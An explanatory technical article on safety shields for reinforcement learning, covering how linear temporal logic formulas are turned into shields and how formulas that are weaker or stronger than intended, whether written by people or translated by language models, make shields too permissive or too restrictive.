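# Shields that allow too much or forbid too much: errors in temporal-logic safety specifications for reinforcement learning

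## How a shield turns a temporal-logic formula into allowed and forbidden actions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. Researchers usually model this as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward for each such transition. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected value of Σ γᵗ rₜ. This is the sum of all future rewards, with a factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

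Learning by trial and error is a problem when errors do damage. A designer can subtract reward for every crash, but the agent then has to crash to learn from the penalty. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review for *Communications of the ACM*, add that even a trained agent making its best decisions may choose an unsafe action. A designer can also cap the expected cost of unsafe behaviour. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, object that such a cap holds only on average, which is often not enough when safety is critical.

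A shield is a separate program that runs alongside the agent, during training and afterwards, and blocks any action that could lead to a violation of a safety rule. Engineers compute it in advance from the rule, written as a temporal-logic formula, and a simplified model of the environment, called the abstraction. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) adapted the idea to learning agents from earlier work on reactive systems (programs that respond continuously to inputs). Later papers call their construction classical shielding.

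### Linear temporal logic

A formula of linear temporal logic (LTL) is true or false of an endless sequence of situations, one for each time step, whereas an ordinary logical formula is true or false of a single situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* entry traces LTL to a 1977 paper by the computer scientist Amir Pnueli. LTL formulas are built from yes-or-no facts, such as "the valve is open", the usual connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), and four operators that refer to time.

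| Operator | Reading | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X p | p holds at the next step | X closed: one step from now, the valve is shut |
| G p | p holds now and at every later step | G ¬collision: the drone never hits anything |
| F p | p holds now or at some later step | F delivered: sooner or later the parcel arrives |
| p U q | q holds at some step, and p holds at every step before it | try U succeed: I keep trying until I succeed |

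X and U are enough to define the other temporal operators. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) defines p U q to hold at step i if q holds at some step j ≥ i and p holds at every step k with i ≤ k < j. F p is then shorthand for "true U p", and G p for ¬F¬p. So p U q can hold only if q eventually holds, which the English word "until" leaves open.

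The operators can be nested. For example, G(sent → (¬marked U acknowledged)) means that every message sent is eventually acknowledged, and that nobody marks it as sent before then. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this example in slightly different symbols.

Shielding depends on the distinction between safety and liveness properties. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) treat a property as a set of infinite executions. It is a safety property if every execution outside the set has a finite beginning, now called a bad prefix, that no continuation can repair. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning can be continued into an execution in the set. G ¬collision is a safety property because no continuation can undo a collision. F delivered is a liveness property because a parcel that has not arrived could still arrive later. With a deadline, as in "the drone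 reaches its target within 30 minutes", the property becomes a safety property, since 30 minutes without reaching the target is a bad prefix. Many formulas mix the two kinds, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, p U q splits into "p does not fail before q happens" and "q happens eventually".

Classical shields accept only safety formulas. A shield has to block an action before it causes a violation, but a liveness property, which requires something to happen eventually, has no identifiable deadline. If the shield forces the drone towards its destination at step 500, it may be intervening unnecessarily, because the agent might have flown there by itself at step 501. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a partial solution in which the shield keeps the drone from draining its battery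 before it arrives, so that success stays possible, and relies on the agent to keep trying every action the shield allows.

### The hot-water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues explain their method using a hot-water tank with a capacity of 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second when the inflow valve is open, and none when it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litres flow out each second. The heater's energy use depends on the water level in a way that isn't specified, so the agent has to learn it. Each second, the agent decides whether the valve is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each new valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear on the valve.

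The formula has four parts, with ∧ between them:

| Part of the formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G(level > 0) | The tank never runs dry |
| G(level < 100) | The tank never fills to the brim |
| G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)) | After a switch from open to closed, the valve stays closed for two further steps |
| G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open)) | After a switch from closed to open, the valve stays open for two further steps |

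The switch itself happens at the step that the single X picks out, so two further steps make three seconds in all.

The shield blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 and closing it when the level is below 4. Both numbers come from synthesis, the automatic computation that turns the formula and the abstraction into a shield, and neither appears in the formula itself.

### From the formula to the winning region

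Synthesis begins by using a standard algorithm to translate the formula into a safety automaton, which is a finite set of states with rules for moving between them. The automaton reads the history one step at a time, each step being a pair of an observation and an action, and its current state records what still matters about the past. For the tank, that means the valve setting and how recently it changed. Every history that breaks the formula leads to an error state, which the automaton can never leave. The automaton's size depends on the rule. A plain "this must never be the case" needs only one state plus the error state. Another of Alshiekh and colleagues' examples, a robot that must not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps, needs a small counter. Goodall and Belardinelli instead use an automaton that accepts exactly the bad prefixes, which expresses the same rule.

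This automaton contains no physics, so it can register an overflow when one happens but can't predict it. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example that a car heading for a cliff must brake long before the edge, when nothing abnormal has happened yet. The abstraction makes prediction possible. It is a second automaton over the same observations and actions, and it must accept every sequence the real environment can produce, though it may accept others. The tank's abstraction contains the ranges for inflow and outflow, but nothing about the heater.

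In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) describe current practice. Engineers model only the features that bear on the safety rule, which keeps the computation small, and at run time a translation function maps each observation to a state of the reduced model. Their software automates most of the remaining work, but they say engineers still have to write the model. Goodall and Belardinelli are more sceptical. They consider classical shielding reasonable only for known environments or simple rules, because engineers often build the abstraction from a pessimistic reading of what they already know.

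The next step combines the two automata into a product, in which each state pairs a state of the formula's automaton with a state of the abstraction. For the tank, the product has 602 states after some merging. Two players then play a safety game on the product. The environment player picks the next observation, the agent player picks the next action, and they alternate forever. The agent player wins if play never reaches the formula's error state. If the environment player makes a move that the abstraction rules out, play passes to what Alshiekh and colleagues call a paradise state, from which the agent player always wins. The shield therefore has to work only in environments that behave as modelled, which excludes a tank with a leak.

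To solve the game, the algorithm works backwards from defeat. Let D₀ be the set of error states, and let δ(g, l, a) be the state that follows g after observation l and action a. The algorithm then repeats

D₍ₖ₊₁₎ = Dₖ ∪ { g : for some observation l, every action a gives δ(g, l, a) ∈ Dₖ }

until a round adds nothing new. Each round collects the states from which the environment player can force play into the losing set, whatever the agent does. Könighofer and colleagues note that the whole computation takes time linear in the size of the game graph. The states that remain at the end form the winning region, W. From any of them the agent can keep to the formula for ever, against every behaviour in the model.

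For the tank, one can do this by hand, counting in whole litres. If the valve must stay open for one more second, the losing levels start at 98, because 2 litres may flow in while none flow out, bringing the level to 100. If it must stay open for two more seconds, they start at 96. Opening the valve commits the agent to three seconds, so the losing levels for that action start at 94. Opening it at 93 leads to 99 at worst, and the agent can then shut the valve to stop the rise. At the lower limit, shutting the valve commits the agent to three seconds in which up to 3 litres may drain. Shutting it at level 3 may therefore empty the tank, while shutting it at level 4 leaves at least 1 litre. The agent can then open the valve, and an inflow of at least 1 litre per second covers an outflow of at most 1.

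The rest is a matter of reading off the result. In game state g, after observation l, the allowed actions are

{ a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W }

and the shield forbids all others. At run time this is little more than a table lookup.

The computation treats every modelled behaviour as possible, likely or not. If the agent tries to open the valve at level 95 while somebody is running a bath, the shield blocks the action even though the level might not rise at all. Könighofer and colleagues concede that this view of the world may be overly conservative, but an absolute guarantee requires it. If the starting state lies outside W, no strategy can satisfy the formula against every modelled behaviour, so the formula is not realizable and no shield for it exists. In the same review, Könighofer and colleagues advise lowering the safety requirements in this case, if possible.

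### Pre-shields and post-shields

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the agent choose first and replaces the action if it is forbidden. (Alshiekh and colleagues call them preemptive and post-posed shields.) When the tank is at level 95 with the valve shut, the pre-shield offers only "close". The post-shield acts only if the agent chooses "open", in which case it sends "close" to the valve instead.

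Pre-shields and post-shields use the same winning region, and each can be converted into the other. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) defines the pre-shield that matches a given post-shield as the list of choices the post-shield would leave unchanged. Converting a pre-shield into a post-shield also requires deciding which action to substitute for a forbidden one.

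The difference is larger for the learning algorithm. A pre-shield needs an algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions as extra input. Several popular algorithms, including proximal policy optimization and deep Q-learning, have versions that do. A post-shield works with any agent, even one whose policy is already fixed, but the reward may come from an action the agent didn't choose. For example, if the agent chooses "open" and the shield sends "close" to the valve, the reward is for "close". Könighofer and colleagues recommend assigning the reward to the action the valve received. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways to treat the refused action. The agent can record a penalty for it or credit it with the reward that the replacement earned. A penalty teaches the agent to avoid forbidden actions, though the final policy may still choose some. If the agent credits refused actions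 instead, it has no reason to stop choosing them. The shield has to stay on after training in both cases.

The agent could also submit a ranking of several actions, and the shield executed the first safe one. This helped in a grid world of 15 by 9 cells with a moving opponent, where only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the optimal path. On the water tank, synthesizing a post-shield took less than a second. Agents using two standard learning algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA, reached an optimal policy with or without the shield, but considerably sooner with it.

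Many newer shields tolerate some risk, because in a windy or crowded environment an absolute rule may leave no action at all. Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of action a in state s as

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · m(s′), summing over all next states s′

where m(s′) is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve from s′ onwards, usually within a fixed number of steps. The shield allows an action if its risk does not exceed a threshold; their sample code uses 15 steps and a threshold of 0.05. If no action qualifies, the shield falls back on the least risky ones. Such a shield has a third input besides the formula and the abstraction, and a designer can set the threshold wrongly too.

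### Correctness and minimal interference

Alshiekh and colleagues proved two theorems about their construction.

By the correctness theorem, every sequence of states and actions that the environment, agent and shield can produce together satisfies the specification automaton, and the shield always leaves the agent at least one action. This follows from the definition of the winning region W. Play starts in W, and from any state in W, whatever observation comes next, some action keeps play in W. The agent therefore always has an allowed action, and play never leaves W. The formula's error state can be reached only after the environment does something the abstraction excludes.

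The minimal-interference theorem states that if the shield forbids action a after some history, then there is an MDP, consistent with that history and the abstraction, in which taking a would lead to a violation with positive probability, no matter what the agent did later. The proof uses an MDP that gives every continuation permitted by the abstraction a positive probability. The shield forbids a only if the environment player could force an error after it. Since the formula is a safety formula, that error occurs after finitely many steps, and every such finite sequence can occur in the constructed MDP. So a shield that allowed a could not guarantee that the formula would hold in every environment that fits the abstraction.

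Heck and colleagues restate the two properties in terms of policies. The shield makes every policy safe and leaves policies that were already safe unchanged. They confirm that both properties hold when the tolerated risk is zero. For any risk threshold strictly between zero and one, they prove that there is a five-state MDP for which no shield achieves both.

Their counterexample can be pictured as two rooms. A random first move takes the agent to the left or right room with equal chance. Each room offers a harmless action and a fatal one, and the tolerated risk is one half. A policy that chooses the fatal action in only one room is therefore safe, but a policy that chooses it in both is not. When the agent chooses the fatal action in the left room, its history doesn't show what it would have done in the right one. Blocking the action may therefore interfere with a safe policy, while allowing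 it in both rooms lets the unsafe policy through.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues nevertheless prove that their probabilistic shield admits every safe policy and no unsafe one. The two results are compatible because, at every step, their agent must choose both an action and a budget of permitted risk for each possible next state. The shield checks that the expected total stays within the remaining budget. An agent that intends to take the fatal action in the left room must assign the right room a budget of zero beforehand.

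All of these guarantees are relative to the inputs. The correctness theorem guarantees that behaviour satisfies the formula the designer supplied. The proof does not involve the intended requirement, meaning the set of behaviours the designers would accept, so the theorem holds even if the formula is missing a part. Minimal interference has the same limit. If the formula is stronger than intended, the shield blocks useful actions and still counts as minimally interfering, because the formula requires blocking them.

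Könighofer and colleagues write in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a shield's guarantees are always relative to its model. If the model leaves out something that matters for safety, the shield cannot prevent the harm. For example, a shield can keep an agent out of every state labelled "collision", but it cannot ensure that a vision system recognises the obstacle. It also cannot protect against reaching a state that the model wrongly treats as harmless. The researchers discuss the specification more briefly, noting that, as with any formal method, people have to understand the problem well and articulate it.

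Some recent work makes shields less dependent on the model. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimate a range for each unknown transition probability from sampled data and compute the shield against the worst case within those ranges, so the guarantee holds in the real environment with high confidence. Their method takes the formula as given and does not account for uncertainty in it.

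## When a formula is weaker or stronger than what was meant

A shield enforces the formula its engineers supplied, so any gap between that formula and what they intended carries over into the agent's behaviour. Comparing two sets of infinite behaviours describes this gap exactly. The set I contains the behaviours that meet the intended requirement, and L(φ), the language of the formula φ, contains every behaviour that satisfies φ. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, call one formula weaker than another if its language strictly contains the other's, and stronger if the reverse holds. (GR(1) is a fragment of LTL for which synthesis is comparatively fast.) Comparing L(φ) with I in the same way gives four cases. The examples in the table use the hot-water tank, whose designers want every new valve setting to last at least three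 seconds.

| Relation | The formula is | The shield is | Hold time in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| L(φ) = I | as intended | as intended | 3 seconds |
| L(φ) ⊋ I | weaker | too permissive | 1 second |
| L(φ) ⊊ I | stronger | too restrictive | 10 seconds |
| Neither contains the other | incomparable | too permissive in some states, too restrictive in others | 10 seconds after opening, 1 second after closing |

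A language model can translate the same English sentence into a formula that is too weak, too strong, or incomparable with what was meant. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) gives the example "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." A model might take this to require mutual TLS, a protocol in which both sides present certificates. It might require a signed token that authorises payments, or an approved network address, in addition to mutual TLS. Or it might accept any valid credential. If the company meant mutual TLS, the versions that add a token or an address are too strong, and the any-credential version is too weak. If the company meant mutual TLS plus the token, the address version is incomparable with that intention, because it allows a request from an approved address without a token and rejects a request with a token from any other address.

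Some evidence exists on how often each case occurs, though none of it comes from shields. Bayat and Jungers (2026), in *NL2RCtrl*, had a language model translate English instructions for a vehicle into LTL, synthesized controllers from the results, and compared the formulas with reference formulas. With a single translation per instruction, an average of 34.52% of instructions led to a controller whose formula was not equivalent to the reference. A controller that satisfies a stronger formula also satisfies the intended one, since all its behaviours lie in L(φ) and therefore in I. When Bayat and Jungers counted only formulas that failed to imply the reference, the figure fell to 22.68%. The difference of 11.84 points, about a third of the errors, must be formulas strictly stronger than the reference. The rest were weaker or incomparable, and the figures don't separate the two.

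*ITPEval* (2026), a benchmark for translating statements between proof assistants, distinguishes weaker translations from stronger ones. Of the 322 translations it checked, 174 were equivalent to the reference, 16 were weaker and none were stronger. For the other 132, entailment failed in both directions. These were mathematical statements rather than safety rules, so the proportions may not carry over, but they are a reason not to assume that failures in both directions are rare.

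Formulas are also hard to rank when neither implies the other. Cavezza, Alrajeh and György (2018), in *A Weakness Measure for GR(1) Formulae*, suggest comparing how much behaviour each permits. G(a ∧ b) and G c are such a pair. At each step, the first permits 2 of the 8 combinations of a, b and c, and the second permits 4, so G c counts as weaker. Their measure generalises this by tracking how fast the number of finite beginnings of permitted runs grows with length.

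The number of behaviours a formula permits is a poor guide to how dangerous it is, though. Georgescu and colleagues give the example of a mine pump with two rules. The pump must run one step after the water is high, and it must be off one step after methane appears, because pumping could ignite the gas. Suppose a designer can keep only one rule. Swapping water with methane and on with off turns one rule into the other, so both permit the same number of behaviours. Anyone who knows what methane does would keep the second rule. Georgescu and colleagues conclude that a repair algorithm working from logic alone should keep both candidates and leave the choice to a person.

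### A stronger formula never unblocks an action

A stronger safety formula gives a shield that is at least as restrictive. Let φ and ψ be safety formulas with L(φ) ⊆ L(ψ), and compute a classical shield for each from the same abstraction. After any given history, the shield for φ forbids every action that the shield for ψ forbids.

The proof is short:

1. Suppose that after some history and a new observation, the shield for φ allows action a. By the definition of the winning region, the agent then has a strategy that, once it has taken a, keeps to φ for ever, whatever the modelled environment does.
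2. Take any infinite behaviour that starts with this history, observation and action and continues under that strategy in a way the abstraction permits. It belongs to L(φ).
3. Since L(φ) ⊆ L(ψ), it also belongs to L(ψ). The same strategy therefore wins the game for ψ.
4. So a leads into the winning region for ψ, and the shield for ψ allows every action that does this.

The proof compares histories rather than game states because the two formulas may produce different automata. Step 4 also requires the shield for ψ to be as permissive as possible. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) describes the classical construction this way, as a strategy that allows any action found in some winning strategy. In *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*, a forerunner of shielding, Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015) rely on an earlier theorem that every safety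 formula with a winning strategy has a maximally permissive one. Formulas with a liveness part may have no maximally permissive strategy.

Strengthening a formula does not always make the shield block more actions. Suppose an engineer adds a rule to the tank's formula that the level never jumps by 50 litres in one second. The formula is now strictly stronger, but the shield stays the same because the abstraction contains no such jump.

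Strengthening a formula can also make it unrealizable, which leaves no shield at all. It can never make an unrealizable formula realizable, because if ψ is unrealizable, the stronger φ is too. Bayat and Jungers found this trade-off when they joined several candidate translations of the same instruction with ∧, which can only make the formula stronger. With up to three candidates joined, the share of instructions that led to a controller whose formula failed to imply the intended one fell from 22.68% to 13.49%, but the share that led to any controller also fell, from 88.54% to 84.55%.

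The ordering can fail for shields that tolerate some risk. Heck and colleagues discuss the δ-shield, which compares an action's risk with that of the safest action available. With δ = ½, it allows an action if its risk is at most twice the minimum. If the safest action carries a 1% risk and another carries 10%, the shield blocks the riskier one. Suppose a stronger rule also forbids another kind of accident, which never coincides with the first and has a 10% chance whatever the agent does. The risks become 11% and 20%. Since 20% is less than twice 11%, the shield now allows the action it previously blocked.

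A shield with a fixed risk threshold usually allows no new actions when its rule is made stronger, because a stronger rule can only raise the risk of each action. The exception occurs when the shield falls back to the least risky action, which may be one that it blocked under the weaker rule.

### What follows for reward and for assumptions

The shield for ψ leaves unchanged every policy that the shield for φ leaves unchanged. The best reward achievable under φ, the stronger formula, therefore cannot exceed the best achievable under ψ, because φ allows only a subset of the same policies. The two rewards are equal if that subset includes a best policy under ψ. By the same argument, weakening a formula can never reduce the worst harm that the shield allows. These comparisons concern achievable outcomes, and what an agent actually learns also depends on how well it searches.

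Wen and colleagues measured the effect on a 3-by-3 grid where two robots took turns moving. The controlled robot had to return to one of two corner cells before a counter of its moves reached a limit, and it had to avoid colliding with the other robot. It earned 1 point whenever the two were diagonally adjacent, and a discount factor of 0.9 capped its total reward at 10. The best reward against a hostile opponent rose with each increase in the limit, from 8.09 at a limit of 4 to 9.86 at a limit of 20. The learning algorithm needed about 28 times as many iterations at a limit of 20 as at a limit of 4.

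In the same experiment, they also replaced the deadline with a liveness requirement that the robot visit one of the corners infinitely often. This requirement is weaker than any of the deadlines, yet the best reward dropped to 5.74. A strategy that allowed every way of satisfying it would have to allow arbitrarily long delays, and therefore also an endless delay, which violates the requirement. The synthesis tool therefore had to produce a strategy that excludes some behaviour that satisfies the requirement, so replacing a deadline with a weaker liveness formula can make the strategy more restrictive.

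The direction of the error reverses for assumptions. Many specifications have the form A → G, where A is an assumption about the environment and G is what the agent guarantees. A behaviour satisfies A → G if it breaks A or satisfies G. Strengthening A means that more behaviours break it, so more behaviours satisfy the whole formula and the shield becomes more permissive. Georgescu and colleagues use a step-by-step version, in which each safety guarantee binds only as long as the assumptions about the environment's moves have held so far. Strengthening an assumption still makes the shield more permissive in this version, because the stronger assumption fails no later than the weaker one, and the guarantee stops binding once it fails.

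The mine pump shows how large the effect can be. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall et al., 2025) combines the two pump rules with an assumption that high water and methane never occur together. With this assumption, a shield exists, and it lets the agent pump when the water is low and there is no methane, which may be useful if the price of pumping varies. Removing the assumption leaves the guarantees unchanged, but no shield exists because high water and methane can then occur together, and the rules would require the pump to be on and off at the same step.

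Acar and Goldweber derive a rule for writing formulas from this asymmetry. A guarantee should be sufficient for the intention, meaning that everything it allows is acceptable. An assumption should be necessary, meaning that it includes nothing beyond what the other party has promised. A designer who is unsure should therefore err toward stronger guarantees and weaker assumptions. Strengthening the whole specification to be safe would loosen the shield wherever it strengthened an assumption.

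### The water tank with other hold times

The tank example lets us quantify these errors. Let k be the number of seconds that each new valve setting must last. In the original formula of Alshiekh and colleagues, k = 3.

The worst-case calculation behind its limits of 93 and 4 works for any k. After an opening, the level can rise by 2k litres and must not exceed 99, so the shield bars opening above 99 − 2k. After a closing, it can fall by k litres and must not drop below 1, so the shield bars closing below k + 1.

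| Hold time k | Highest level for opening | Lowest level for closing | Levels that permit both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 97 | 2 | 96 |
| 3 seconds | 93 | 4 | 90 |
| 10 seconds | 79 | 11 | 69 |
| 60 seconds | none | no shield | none |

A longer hold gives a stronger formula, and the ranges in the table nest inside one another, as the monotonicity result requires. With k = 60, opening the valve could add 120 litres to a 100-litre tank, so the agent can never open it safely. It can't leave the valve closed either, because the tank may drain. The formula is therefore unrealizable, as it already is at k = 50. With k = 49 a shield still exists, but it permits opening the valve only when the level is 1 litre.

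If the valve's hardware imposes the three-second hold but the engineer leaves it out of the formula, the result is the shield for k = 1, which lets the agent open the valve at 97 litres. One second later the tank may hold 99 litres, and the shield signals the valve to close. The hardware keeps it open for two more seconds, in which the total can rise to 101 and then 103 litres, although the tank holds only 100. The shield also lets the agent close the valve at 2 litres, and the tank may be empty two seconds later.

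The error here is partly in the abstraction, which assumes that the valve executes every command immediately. If the hold had only been a rule to limit wear, leaving it out would have let the agent wear out the valve, but the tank would not have overflowed.

If the engineer instead writes ten seconds where the designers meant three, the shield blocks the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds between 80 and 93 litres, although the intended rule allows it. It also makes the agent wait up to seven seconds longer than necessary before reversing a decision. The tank doesn't overflow, but the agent loses options it might have used to save energy.

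A formula can also be too strong in one part and too weak in another. Suppose it requires ten seconds after opening and one second after closing, when the designers meant three seconds for both. The highest level at which the shield allows opening is then 79 litres instead of 93, so it forbids openings from 80 to 93 litres that it should allow. The lowest level at which it allows closing is 2 litres instead of 4, so it allows closings at 2 and 3 litres that it should forbid. If the hardware holds the valve for three seconds, the tank can run dry. An engineer who tested this shield only on a nearly full tank would find it too restrictive and might loosen the wrong rule.

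### Why a small edit can change so much

Changing the hold time from 49 to 50 seconds removes the shield, even though the two formulas differ only on behaviours in which some setting lasts exactly 49 seconds. This happens because the losing states are computed backward.

When the tank holds 1 litre and the valve is closed with its hold expired, the agent can open the valve under the 49-second rule. Under the 50-second rule, opening it could overflow the tank and waiting could empty the tank, so the algorithm marks the state as losing. At 2 litres the level may fall to 1 in the next second, so that state is losing too, and the same reasoning applies at each level up to 99 litres. Every state with a closed valve is therefore losing. The states with an open valve are also losing, because the agent may have to close the valve to prevent an overflow.

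Some slips change the meaning substantially even before synthesis. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), a paper on checking machine translations of English instructions into temporal logic, describes an instruction that requires two objects to overlap for ten time units without a break, starting between time 12 and time 17. The generated formula had the right structure but gave the inner window as 20 to 30 instead of 0 to 10. By the usual convention, the inner window is counted from a moment within the outer one. The formula therefore required an overlap starting at time 32 or later, whereas the instruction can be complete by time 27 at the latest. The correct and generated formulas differ in only two numbers, but neither implies the other.

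For this reason, *Automated Repair of Unrealisable LTL Specifications Guided by Model Counting* (Brizzio, Sánchez and colleagues, 2021) uses two separate measures of how far a repaired specification departs from the original. Syntactic similarity compares the texts, and semantic similarity estimates how many behaviours the repair preserves or removes. Neither measure alone predicts how a shield will change, because that also depends on the abstraction. For example, the rule against 50-litre jumps excludes many behaviours that the formula would otherwise allow, but it has no effect on how the tank behaves.

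An engineer therefore has to look at the synthesized result, which is hard to read. In *Explainable Reactive Synthesis*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and Torfah (2020) consider this difficulty the main disadvantage of synthesis. Their method starts with a simple specification, adds the desired properties one by one, and explains each change to the implementation with a trace that shows why the previous version no longer suffices. For the tank, an engineer could begin with the two rules about the water level and add the three-second hold. The highest level at which opening is allowed would drop from 97 to 93, and the trace 97, 99, 101 would show why.

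## How wrong formulas come to be written

A person can write a shield's formula, a language model can translate it from an English requirement, or a program can infer it from recordings of correct behaviour. People often leave things out, which usually makes the rule too loose. Language models produce some rules that are too loose and others that are too strict. Inference from a few correct examples tends to produce rules that are too strict, but it can also miss a rule altogether if the demonstrators had some other reason to avoid the danger.

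### Human authors

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) grew out of a colloquium talk on robot planning. The speaker's short introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed, although some listeners knew the logic. The researchers then tested students and specialists in four rounds over two years. In the first round, students wrote questions for one another, and the researchers kept those that caused the most confusion. In the later rounds, participants translated between LTL and English sentences about a panel of coloured lights or a locomotive.

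| Round | Participants | Wrong answers, LTL to English | Wrong answers, English to LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2020) | 90 students | used to develop the questions | used to develop the questions |
| 2 (2021) | 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 3 (2021) | 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 4 (2022) | 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

Writing formulas was harder than reading them, even for the researchers, most of whom worked at least partly in formal methods. The participants had no tool to check what their formulas meant, so engineers with such a tool might do better. But a tool that compares a system with a formula can't detect a mistake that both contain.

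The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out a G. In the hot-water tank example, the rule that a newly closed valve stays closed for three seconds is G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)). Without the G, the rule covers only a switch between the first two steps. If an engineer leaves the G out of both hold rules, the shield behaves after the first few seconds like the one for a one-second hold, and it can let the tank overflow if the hardware holds the valve for longer. Leaving out a G at the front of a formula always loosens it, because whatever holds at every step also holds at the first.

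Another mistake leaves the shield with no effect at all. When asked to write that the red light is on in exactly one state, some participants, including researchers, wrote F(red ∧ X G ¬red). This formula lets the light go on and off many times before it goes off for good, because F can refer to any red state. The participants seem to have assumed that it refers to the first. Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper.

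Suppose an engineer uses this pattern to write F(dose ∧ X G ¬dose) for a pump that must release a chemical exactly once. After any number of doses, the agent can still satisfy the formula by giving one more and then stopping. The formula is therefore a pure liveness property with no bad prefix, so a classical shield would block nothing. The correct formula is F dose ∧ G(dose → X G ¬dose), and a shield can enforce its second half by blocking the second dose.

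An unnecessary G can have the opposite effect. Suppose a heater must stay off until the tank has been filled, which in LTL is off U filled. Some participants wrote formulas of the form G(off) U filled. If the tank isn't full at the start, this formula requires the heater to be off at every step, even after filling, so a shield that enforced it would never let the agent heat the water.

The same group later ran five more surveys for *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues). Three covered a version of LTL for finite sequences, which researchers also use in reinforcement learning. Students in a British university course on self-programming agents got 21% of the formulas they wrote wrong one year and 25% the next. Attendees at a research symposium on this logic got 34% wrong, though they had only 15 minutes for the survey. The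 other two surveys covered ordinary LTL in an American course on embedded systems. Students there got 66% of the formulas they wrote wrong before the first lecture on LTL and 63% after it, when the questions were harder.

Some of the beginners thought that XXX red covers three steps, when it refers only to the third step from now. Asked to write that red cannot stay on for three states in a row, they answered G ¬XXX red. The rule that the robot must not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps has the same form, and the correct formula for it is G ¬(bomb ∧ X bomb ∧ XX bomb). The beginners' version, G ¬XXX bomb, forbids the robot to be on a bomb at the fourth step or any later one, but doesn't restrict the first three steps. Neither formula implies the other, so a shield built from the beginners' version would make both kinds of error: it would let the robot stay on a bomb for the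 first three steps and then bar it from harmless crossings.

Finite sequences cause other errors. In the finite version of the logic, X p is false at the last step because there is no next step. If an engineer reuses the tank's hold rule for episodes of fixed length, every switch must be followed by at least two more steps. The agent therefore can't switch the valve in the last two seconds of an episode, which the designers never meant to forbid. The finite version has a second "next" operator that is always true at the last step, and using it in the rule's consequence removes the problem.

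Greenman and colleagues sorted wrong answers by type of mistake, which allows a rough estimate of how often mistakes loosen or tighten a rule. In rounds 2 to 4 of the first study, the coders attached 206 labels to wrong formulas, sometimes several to one formula. Two categories that mostly loosen a rule account for 106 of these labels. One is mistakes with G, which people omitted more often than they added when writing formulas, and the other is other missing constraints. Another 38 labels belong to the categories for a missing F, which usually tightens a rule, and for misuse of G, F or U, often through an extra operator. The estimate is rough because a missing G inside the condition of an if-then rule tightens the rule. It also comes from questions that the researchers chose because they were confusing.

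### Language models

*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025) collected 112 requirements from two spacecraft systems. One system points the craft or its solar panels at the Sun, and the other manages the thrusters. When asked to translate the requirements into formulas without worked examples, GPT-4o got 49 right. It found 98.5% of the basic facts in the requirements, so its main difficulty was combining those facts.

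In one requirement, a navigation system's output "will be set to" one of four computations once a certain mode is valid. GPT-4o's translation is too strong because it requires this at the moment the mode becomes valid, while the reference formula allows the system time to decide. If the system can't decide instantly, no strategy can satisfy GPT-4o's formula.

The reference translation of another requirement is doubtful too. While the craft navigates with two inertial modules, it must average their angles, unless it switches to one module or the GPS signal returns. GPT-4o's translation requires the average whenever neither exception holds. The reference is G(dual → (average U (single ∨ gps))), which by the definition of U also requires one of the exceptions to happen eventually, although the English sentence does not. If the agent controls neither event, the reference is unrealizable. People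 also commonly forget this requirement of U, as did half of the students in the second round of *Little Tricky Logic* and 9 of the 11 in the fourth.

**"Eventually" in place of a deadline.** With the method that Ma and colleagues propose, which first breaks each requirement into a tree of smaller parts, GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 88.4%. The remaining errors came from ambiguous wording. One requirement told a control system to start adjusting its heading "as soon as possible" after a verified command. The model used F, although the engineers meant the next step. Compare three versions of the rule:

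| Formula | What a shield can enforce |
|---|---|
| G(command → X adjust) | The adjustment starts at the next step |
| G(command → (X adjust ∨ XX adjust ∨ XXX adjust)) | The agent may wait two steps and must start by the third |
| G(command → F adjust) | Nothing, since the agent can always start later |

The third formula is the weakest. A classical shield for it would let an aircraft ignore the command for 500 steps, or forever. A synthesis tool that accepts liveness formulas may instead produce an overly restrictive strategy, as one did for Wen and colleagues' robots.

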